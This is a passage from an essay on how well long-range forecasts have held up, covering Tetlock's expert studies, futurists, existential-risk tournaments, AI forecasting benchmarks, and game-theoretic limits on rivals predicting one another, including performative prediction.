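If competition does decide the future, foreseeing it may not help anyone change it. Assadi points out that if rivalry has overridden leaders' choices before, efforts to stop it now may well fail too. But competition removes practices much more slowly when they put their followers at only a slight disadvantage. With a disadvantage of only 0.01% per generation, a practice would take about 138,000 generations to fall from half the population to one in a million. Someone who wanted to influence a competitive far future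 might therefore do better to spread values that barely disadvantage those who hold them than to ask rivals to give up an advantage.

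## How accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead have been

Nobody will be able to check Hanson's forecast of life at the edge of settled space for a very long time. But it is possible to check some forecasts written decades ago about outcomes that rival states, inventors and customers have since decided. There is much less evidence on the accuracy of these forecasts than on that of statistical, population and climate models, and the best of it comes from one small study.

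### Expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock asked 13 people nuclear questions in 1988 and another 34 in 1997, and he and his colleagues scored both rounds in 2022. The 1997 forecasters also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Nine of these happened within 25 years, compared with 5 of the 42 nuclear cases.

Some forecasters in each round were specialists. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons or strategy. In 1997, 11 of the 34 had written about nuclear weapons and nine about secession, civil war or border disputes. The rest were well-educated people from other fields.

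The table compares their average Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of two simple rules. One rule predicts no change every time. The other gives every country the true base rate for that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | How often it happened | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
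| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three horizons, nuclear experts did better than non-experts, averaging 0.034 against 0.057. Border experts averaged 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092, a gap small enough to be chance. Experts and non-experts both beat the two simple rules at 10 and 25 years, even on borders.

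Nuclear experts did better than non-experts mainly because they could better tell which countries were likely to become nuclear powers. In forecasts 25 years ahead, experts gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the others, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts also raised fewer false alarms. They put a country's chances above 50% on 66 occasions and were wrong on 15 of them, while non-experts did so on 83 occasions and were wrong on 37.

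As the horizon lengthened, forecasters' errors grew about 2.5 times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons. More frequent border changes don't fully explain this, because the score for always giving the base rate worsened by 0.08 on both topics between 5 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, forecasters did no better than that rule at 5 years but beat it at 25. On borders, their lead over it shrank slightly, from 0.03 to 0.02.

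Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people understand the engineering of a bomb much better than the politics that moves a border. The number of actors may matter too, since a government can decide on its own to build a bomb, while a border usually moves only after two or more sides fight or bargain. But the study compares only two topics, which differ in many ways, so it can't show which difference was responsible.

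Nuclear forecasts also depended on how rival states would respond to one another. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The forecaster was unsure about the Middle East because Israel and the United States were watching it. Tetlock and colleagues chose this example because it turned out well, but they say the pattern of forecasts suggests that other nuclear experts reasoned the same way.

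They think four questions might reproduce most of that reasoning: whether the state has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, strikes or aid could persuade it to stop. A state is at high risk if the answers to the first two are yes and the answers to the last two are no. Someone could use these questions without being able to predict each move the rivals would make.

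### Weaknesses of the study

The five nuclear events involved only three countries, because both rounds asked about Pakistan and North Korea. Ethiopia accounts for three of the nine border changes. The forecasters also spent only roughly a minute on each country.

The forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. This rounding hardly affects Brier scores, because someone who believed in a 4% chance but wrote 0% would lose only 0.04², or 0.0016, on average. But a planner would treat a 4% chance of a disaster very differently from no chance.

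A logarithmic score reflects this better. It is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. Tetlock and colleagues counted each forecast of 0% as 1%, so someone who believed in a 4% chance but answered 0% would score 4.6 instead of 3.2 if the event happened.

The choice of questions also favoured the forecasters, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately picked things that change slowly to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success. A sceptic could say that the nuclear experts did better only because they knew that Sweden and Brazil had given up their programmes. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts still did better on just the three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers. That is a weak test, because all three events happened, so anyone who gave high probabilities would score well. But the experts also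 did better when Tetlock and colleagues added Iran, and then Iraq, Syria and Libya, none of which had declared a bomb by 2022.

A forecaster can also score well with bad reasoning. Suppose one forecaster in 1997 gave North Korea's government a 20% chance of surviving ten years and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it did. Another gave it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of building a bomb if it did. Both would forecast an 18% chance that the government would survive and build a bomb, so they would get the same score on that question. Yet they disagree sharply about how likely the government was to survive and how likely it was to build a bomb if it did, both of which a diplomat would want to know.

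Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and optimists bet on the results of future studies to help settle their disagreement. For example, sceptics might predict that experts will have no advantage beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and optimists might predict an advantage of 0.2, give or take 0.15. In this study the nuclear experts' advantage was 0.40, which would count against the sceptics, while the border experts had none, which would support them. But nobody had made these bets before seeing the results.

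### Small risks over long periods

If an event has a chance f of happening in each of T periods, its chance of happening at least once is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% yearly risk therefore becomes 63.4% over a century, and a 20% chance in five years becomes 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Tetlock and colleagues used this formula to check whether people's longer forecasts were consistent with their five-year ones. The longer forecasts differed from the formula's results by eight percentage points on average. Most people whose five-year forecasts were 10% or more raised them too little for longer periods. Nuclear experts came closest to the formula.

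Small errors in estimates of yearly risk matter a lot over centuries. If the risk of nuclear war is 0.1% a year, there is a 98% chance of 25 years without one. If it is 1% a year, the chance is still 78%, so 25 years without nuclear war would be weak evidence for either figure over the other. Yet over a thousand years, the first figure implies a 63% chance of war and the second makes war almost certain.

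In 1997 the forecasters also gave the chances that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Forecasters | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

There was no nuclear war in the first 25 years, so the experts have the better scores so far. If there had been one by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true risk was tiny or as high as 5% a year. Even at 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years.

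The experts' better record also doesn't help much with the later dates, because the two groups' forecasts are nearly the same by the 50-year mark.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Thousands of older forecasts exist, and in theory they could make up for the small size of Tetlock's study. When Muehlhauser looked for lessons in them in 2019, he found very few. Vague wording and missing probabilities were part of the problem, and he often couldn't find the facts needed to check a forecast. For example, one forecast from 1967 was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. Researchers checking it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

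Even when a forecast proves clearly right or wrong, the result may be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. Whether that was impressive depends on how accurate a forecast based on extending the existing trend would have been. Muehlhauser found that older forecasting exercises rarely allowed such comparisons.

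The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises later checked the results. The exercises rarely used experiments that could show why one method did better than another. Tetlock's study avoids several of these problems because its questions were fairly precise and its forecasters gave probabilities, but it is only one study.

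### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Karnofsky wanted to know whether people could say anything useful about AI decades ahead, and he tried a simpler approach. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who had thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and ignored the fiction. The table covers predictions reaching at least 30 years ahead.

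| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. In 1949 Clarke wrongly predicted that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983.

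Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's was solid and Heinlein's was bad. Of the predictions that Arb rated difficult, again leaving out the ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky concluded that the three had done about as well as one would expect from thoughtful people who weren't trying very hard.

A stricter judge could count the ambiguous predictions as wrong, which would bring all three writers' accuracy down to 40% or less. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Some predictions were very safe. Heinlein got credit for saying there would be no time travel, and Karnofsky himself noticed that many of Clarke's successes amounted to saying that progress wouldn't be too exciting. Arb's staff also had to guess, decades later, how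 difficult each prediction had been when it was made.

Still, all three writers were less accurate about how technology would interact with the economy or culture than about what it would be able to do. Together, they were right on 110 of 216 predictions about technology alone (51%), but on only 61 of the other 173 (35%). Karnofsky gives the figures for technology alone, and subtracting them from the totals gives the rest. The gap may be due to the millions of customers, employers and officials whose decisions determine what happens to a technology once engineers have made it possible. It could also come from how Arb chose or scored the predictions, so it is suggestive at best.

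Professional futurists did no better. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 and 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which used volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions, found that he could not claim to have been right more than half the time. By his own count, he was right on 102 of 108. According to Karnofsky, a later assessment of the 2019 predictions found almost three times as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true. Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were considerably less accurate than his ten-year ones, though he used much the same method for both.

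About 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* came true. Karnofsky reports that Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as claiming 90–95% confidence. At 90% confidence, being right 45% of the time gives a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so a planner who trusted the forecasts with that confidence would have done worse than one who ignored them. Karnofsky points out that people can have interesting ideas about the future even if they are far too sure of them.

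### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Some of the forecasts extend to 2100. The organisers hoped that accuracy on the short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, all at horizons under three years. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both easily beat members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending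 the trend either.

Superforecasters and experts badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Better language models improve scores on many tests at once, so these four errors count for less than four independent ones would.

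The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply too cautious about all new technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy scores and their views about the risks by 2100. Accuracy over two years may still predict accuracy over eighty, but nobody knows yet which long-range forecasts are right. For now, a planner can't settle a disagreement about 2100 by asking which side has been more accurate. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, which will allow a comparison at eight years.

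*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. General forecasting skill apparently didn't make up for knowing less about a fast-changing field.

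### How *AI 2027* has done so far

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop up to 2027. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had written a similar story in 2021 that stopped at 2026. The group said it was highly uncertain, but it included many numbers in the new story that people could check.

All the AI 2027 forecasts scored so far looked ahead about a year or less. The forecasters graded their own predictions for 2025, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that the quantities they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, progress expected in 12 months would take about 18.

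One forecast was that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the best score was 80% in August and 82% at the end of September. One would expect a miss this small when people extend a steep trend by a few months.

Part of the low overall grade comes from estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody knows how to measure well. The AI Futures Project now thinks it overestimated this speed-up even for early 2025, before the story began. The speed-up has grown since then, but from a lower starting point, so the authors argue that the grade may be too harsh. One of them also told the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the forecast.

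*AI 2027 tracker*, an outside assessment from April 2026, classed 14 of 53 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Its headline figure of 51% combines the predictions that were confirmed, ahead or on track, but only 26% were confirmed. Leaving out the emerging and not yet testable predictions would raise the headline figure to 87%. Because the score depends so much on how one counts, the tracker is more useful as a list of what happened.

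Kokotajlo's longer forecasts have also moved quickly. According to *AI 2027 tracker*, in early 2026 he brought forward his median date for AI that can fully automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but a planner shouldn't rely much on an exact date three years away when one update moves it by more than a year.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI may become the best forecaster available. The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. As Epoch AI explains, the questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Software uses databases to generate the others, such as whether a share price will rise.

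In October 2025, the best AI model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in about 15 months. By July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. A test comparing the accuracy of one leading system, from the company Cassi AI, with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data were quite consistent with equal skill, but also with a modest difference either way.

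Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), it said the claim relied on the database questions, which suit AI best. On market questions in April 2026, superforecasters still led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8. In *Not So Fast*, it added that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but the second complaint is fair, and the institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

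On its market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, so they can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) covers the 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, that the benchmark had tested by August. Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none clearly beat it. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest.

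Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also put the best AI systems close to the best professionals. It estimated in July 2026 that the professionals led by 36 points to 31, and expected parity in about six months. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, doubted that anyone had tested earlier claims of parity strictly enough to rule out luck or leaked answers.

None of this is evidence about long-range forecasting. The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, so its comparisons reach at most about two years ahead. Copying a market price also won't help with questions about 2060, because few markets run that long. Researchers could avoid a 25-year wait by training a model only on text written before 1990 and asking it about 2015. They would have to make sure the training data contained no later text, and even then they would be testing the model on the same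 single history as everyone else.

### From decades to centuries

Tetlock and colleagues tried to project their results further ahead by fitting a curve to how the Brier score worsens with the horizon t:

Brier score = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

Here α and β are positive numbers chosen to fit the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years. On this projection, nuclear experts forecasting a century ahead would still beat someone who always answered 50%, while border forecasters would lose that advantage just after 50 years.

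These projections are doubtful because the curve may describe the first few decades well but can't be right for centuries. As t grows, the score approaches 1, which is the score for being completely certain and wrong every time. A forecaster who knows nothing about the year 2500 can answer 50% and score 0.25, and even that is a low standard for events as rare as a country acquiring nuclear weapons.

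A forecaster can be confident about some things centuries ahead without any special skill. About 23% of the disputed borders and possible secessions in the study led to a change within 25 years. If that rate stayed constant, about 64% would do so within a century and more than 99% within 500 years. A forecaster could therefore be very confident that nearly all of these disputes would eventually change the 1997 map, but would have no idea who would hold the land.

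Even this forecast assumes that states will go on splitting and fighting at the same rate. A singleton might keep every border fixed, or a period of rapid conquest might redraw them all within a decade. The 25-year record can't show how likely either is, because neither happened during it. The remaining predictions by Tetlock's forecasters can be checked in 2047 and 2097, and they are all about whether anyone will have used a nuclear weapon in combat.

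## Whether actors who are predicting one another can succeed

Tetlock's forecasters were outsiders, so their predictions didn't affect events such as India's decision on whether to test a bomb. Rival governments and firms have a harder time predicting one another, because each acts on its forecast and the others can see what it does. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), proved that in some games perfectly rational players never learn to predict one another. Their theorem depends on strict assumptions, and other researchers have found ways for players to succeed when those assumptions are dropped.

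### Pennies for prizes

Foster and Young's example is the game of matching pennies. Two players, A and B, simultaneously turn a penny heads or tails up. If the pennies match, B gives A a prize; otherwise, A gives B one. When the prize is always a dollar, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails at random with equal odds. Neither can then predict the other's next choice, but each can correctly predict the odds.

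Foster and Young then change the prizes:

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A plays tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

Suppose two players, A and B, each choose heads or tails once a day. A wants their choices to match, and B wants them to differ. Their preferences never change, but neither knows how much the other values each prize. B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails is due next. A expects tails, so A plays tails for certain. But if B is good at predicting A, B expects this and plays heads, so A's forecast is wrong because A acted on it.

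Any pair of confident forecasts fails, because A wants to match B's choice of heads or tails and B wants to avoid a match. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them is choosing at random. A perfectly rational player will choose at random only if they expect to do equally well with either option, since even a tiny advantage for heads would make them play heads every time.

Suppose B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will play heads. If u is the value B puts on each outcome, B is indifferent only if

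0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake)

This means B's gain from drinking a coke rather than buying a cone must be exactly 0.873/0.127 (about 6.874) times B's gain from eating chips rather than buying a shake, so even a ratio of 6.88 would not satisfy this condition.

B's tastes were fixed before the game began, so they could fit a forecast based on ten days of play only by coincidence. Ten days allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so B's method could have produced at most about a million different forecasts. Because B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, the probability that they fit one of those forecasts exactly is zero. The same is true on every later day, so each day at least one player is forecasting badly.

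### What the theorem covers

This argument, which Foster and Young take from the economist J. S. Jordan, works for players who care only about today's prize. Patient players might reward and punish each other in patterns that involve no randomness, and each might learn the other's pattern. Foster and Young rule this out for games in which one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss:

1. Suppose both players come to forecast each other well. Each can roughly break even by tossing a coin every day, so neither can expect to win much from the other.
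2. If one of them almost always made the same choice on some day, the other could foresee it, win that day's prize and toss coins from then on. That would be a bigger win than step 1 allows, so both must be choosing at random, and must keep doing so for many days in a row.
3. They would do this only if they were exactly indifferent, which has probability zero.

The theorem starts from a two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium has both players randomizing over all their options. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range of width λ, and each player learns only their own payoffs. If λ is small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. A player counts as learning to predict if their average squared error shrinks to zero, even if they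 occasionally make bad forecasts. The result holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn from past moves.

For other games the result is weaker. If random, normally distributed amounts are added to the payoffs of any finite game, there is some probability, possibly tiny, that the players will fail, because the new payoffs might resemble those of matching pennies. Foster and Young also became more cautious about how often the forecasts fail. In a draft they wrote that someone is badly wrong in almost every period, but in the abstract published in 2001 they claimed only "a positive fraction of the time".

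The theorem assumes that players optimise exactly, that their payoffs are private and that they learn only from each other's moves. In *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (2016), Young finds the assumption about private payoffs realistic, since a player can at most hope to know the range of a rival's payoffs. But he sees little or no evidence that people optimise exactly. The theorem also leaves out what governments learn about each other from spies, inspectors and published budgets.

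An outside observer may predict much better than the players. Suppose each player assumes that the other will keep playing heads as often as before, and chooses the best reply. In games like matching pennies, the long-run share of heads then approaches the equilibrium odds, even though the players keep misjudging each other's next move. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and chance shifts each payoff by at most 0.05, those odds lie between 47.5% and 52.5%. An observer who knew that the players learned this way could forecast the share of heads over many years to within a few percentage points, without knowing either player's exact payoffs.

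### Beliefs that include the truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, had reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They considered rational players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the strategies that best fit the moves so far. Kalai and Lehrer showed that if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to the strategy the other is really using, both will eventually predict the rest of the game accurately and play a Nash equilibrium, at least approximately.

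For example, suppose B always alternates, starting with tails. A initially gives this strategy a probability of one in a thousand and otherwise thinks B is tossing a fair coin. Each move that fits the pattern doubles the odds in favour of alternation. A gives it a probability of about 51% after ten moves and 99.9% after twenty. If A had started at zero, the probability would have stayed at zero no matter how many moves A saw.

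But a strategy here is a complete plan for responding to anything that might happen, including how the player will learn, and there are too many plans for any belief to cover them all. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that every forecasting method has an opponent it can't predict. This opponent plays heads whenever the method puts the chance of heads at 50% or less, and tails otherwise, so the forecast is always off by at least 50 percentage points.

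Players therefore have to concentrate on a smaller set of plausible plans, such as those that a short computer program could carry out. Nachbar showed that in many games, including matching pennies, a player who can predict every plan in the set needs a more complicated plan, outside the set, to take advantage of those predictions. For instance, if both players think the other is tossing a biased coin, each will count the other's heads and play the best reply to the count, so neither will be tossing a coin. In the published version, Nachbar concludes that each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

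Nachbar claims only that cautious beliefs don't guarantee success, not that players are likely to fail. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar asks too much, because players don't need to be able to predict foolish plans that no rational opponent would follow. If they only have to predict rational play, cautious beliefs can work in many coordination games, where players gain by fitting in with each other, but such beliefs still fail in matching pennies. So it matters a great deal whether actors want others to predict them, as two countries joining their railways do, or want to stay unpredictable, as a general planning a surprise attack does.

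Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found a very large set of strategies that avoids Nachbar's problem (*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, 2025). The set contains every strategy a computer could carry out, and best replies to any reasonable beliefs about the set. The usual obstacle is that A has to simulate B, who is simulating A, and so on without end. They avoid this with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that all players can ask what any program is likely to do, even a program that uses the oracle itself. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to play heads or tails, then plays the other side. The oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program plays each side half the time and neither answer is wrong.

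The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs until heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them, a coincidence that Foster and Young showed has probability zero. This is possible because Wyeth and colleagues don't let payoffs take arbitrary values in a continuous range. Foster and Young's theorem assumes that payoffs can, so it still holds. A computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close it has come at any point. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar oracle for agents that are part of the world they are predicting. These results show that rational players can in principle hold consistent beliefs about each other, but not that any real government could work those beliefs out.

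### Players who are only roughly rational

The theorem also doesn't apply to players who are slightly less than rational. Someone who plays heads 51% of the time when it is slightly better, and 99% when it is much better, chooses at random without being exactly indifferent between heads and tails. Small changes in their forecasts then lead to small changes in what they do.

*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003) studies players who test theories about each other. Each player picks a theory about the other at random, such as "B plays heads 30% of the time", and plays a nearly best reply. Every so often, the player compares the theory with the opponent's recent moves and, if the gap is too large, picks a new theory at random. For any ε above zero, if the tests are long enough and the tolerance is small enough, play is close to a Nash equilibrium at least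 1 − ε of the time. The players don't need to know anything about each other's payoffs.

But random search can take a very long time. Suppose each player has ten theories to choose from, only one combination of theories passes everyone's tests, and all players pick again after every failure. Two players would need about 100 attempts on average. Ten players would need ten billion, which is too many for firms that test their theories about each other once a year.

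*Collective motion of predictive swarms* describes a simulation in which agents competed for a resource and acted on predictions of the future. Even a little foresight made the group unlikely to reach a stable state. A few predictors did well among many agents that simply moved towards more of the resource, but when most agents were predictors, those with more foresight got less of it. The simulation used one simple model, so it is weak evidence about firms or states, but it suggests that forecasting may help an actor less once its rivals can do it too.

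### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster who publishes a forecast faces a similar problem, because the public may react to it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), economists tried to answer him in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, while Herbert Simon dealt with elections, where voters may move towards the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect).

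Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote and some voters like to back a winner, so that

outcome = 0.30 + 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 50% leads to a result of 55%, so it is wrong. But a forecast of 60% leads to a result of 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 60%, so it is correct. The pollster can find this forecast by setting the outcome equal to the forecast and solving x = 0.30 + 0.5x.

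A self-consistent forecast like this always exists if people's reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%.

Even when a forecast exists that would stay correct after voters react to it, pollsters may not be able to find it by trial and error. A pollster who used each election's result as the next forecast would go from 50% to 55%, 57.5% and 58.75%, halving the distance to the correct forecast of 60% each time. But if voters react strongly against the favourite, the outcome might be 110% − 1.2 × forecast. A forecast of 50% would then be correct, but a forecast of 52% would lead to a result of 47.6%, and forecasting 47.6% next would lead to 52.9%. The error grows by a fifth each time. Pollsters don't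 know which kind of voter they face, because published studies disagree about how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are, as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*.

If people's reaction to a forecast isn't continuous, there may be no forecast that is still correct after they react. For example, suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is above 50%, which cuts the real chance to 10%. Otherwise they use the road, and the chance is 90%. Whatever number the forecaster announces will be wrong. Perfectly rational players in matching pennies react just as abruptly, switching completely from heads to tails when their forecast of the other player's move crosses some threshold.

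*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics who think that real people's reactions are rarely continuous and that the 1954 result therefore rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved model of an economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

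There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose that when analysts put the chance of a bank failing at f, depositors react so that the real chance becomes 3f² − 2f³. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would all be correct. A forecast of 40% makes the real chance 35%, and one of 60% makes it 65%, so repeated updates would move any forecast other than 50% towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. Analysts who could choose between forecasts of 0% and 100% would decide whether the bank survived, and would have perfect Brier scores either way.

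Machine-learning researchers study this problem as "performative prediction". For instance, a lender might charge higher interest to borrowers whom its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the chance of default is 5% plus half the predicted chance. A prediction of 10% would then be correct, because 10% of borrowers would default. If the lender predicted 4% instead, 7% would default, so the less accurate prediction would be better for borrowers.

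*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however people react, but that these predictions are often undesirable. The proof uses a statistical definition of accuracy, under which a forecast is good if a chosen set of tests can't distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at the forecast odds. Forecasts can therefore look accurate on average even when no single number would be right. On the road with the jams, a forecaster could toss a coin each morning and announce either a 49% or a 51% chance of a jam. Jams would occur on about half of all days, so the forecasts would pass any test that treated 49% and 51% as the same. But on the days when drivers used the road, they would be stuck in a jam nine times out of ten.

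### From the next move to the next century

Foster and Young's theorem is about predicting the next move in a game that never changes. Over a century, the players, their aims and their options all change, so the theorem is a poor guide to what anyone can foresee. These changes also weaken the hopeful results, because Kalai and Lehrer's players need to learn from many moves in the same game. States that renegotiate a treaty every 25 years have only four negotiations to learn from in a century.

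Players who learn to predict the near future also won't necessarily learn to predict the distant future. Norman's measure of how close two sets of beliefs are gives each period half the weight of the one before. If each period is a year, two forecasts that agree for ten years and then disagree completely differ by at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. Players who had learned almost perfectly by this measure could still be entirely wrong about what will happen in fifty years.

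Kalai and Lehrer's result does cover the whole future, but it requires much more of the players' initial beliefs. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, explain that this requirement is fairly weak in a game with a fixed number of rounds but much stronger in an endless game, because it then also covers events that nobody could observe in a finite time.

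A pollster whose errors halve at each election could reduce an error of ten percentage points to less than one in four elections. Someone who publishes a forecast for 2100 can't improve it this way, because 2100 will happen only once. Governments will have decades to react to the forecast and each revision, and nobody knows now how strongly they will react. Even if a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster has no series of past results from which to find it.

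An outsider could still forecast the distant future of rivals who can't forecast each other, if their average behaviour is what matters. In matching pennies, the share of heads over a thousand days may be easy to forecast even though each day's moves are not. But if the players were two nuclear powers and a single surprise attack could end the game, knowing how often they usually attack would be much less useful than knowing what they would do next.

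## Whether many actors who learn from experience settle down

The rivals in Foster and Young's theorem may never learn to predict one another, but people can settle into a routine without predicting what others will do. Drivers can keep taking whichever road has been quicker lately, and firms can repeat whatever sold well last year. A forecaster can expect such habits to continue if they settle down, but otherwise can only hope that the ups and downs average out.

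### How researchers test this

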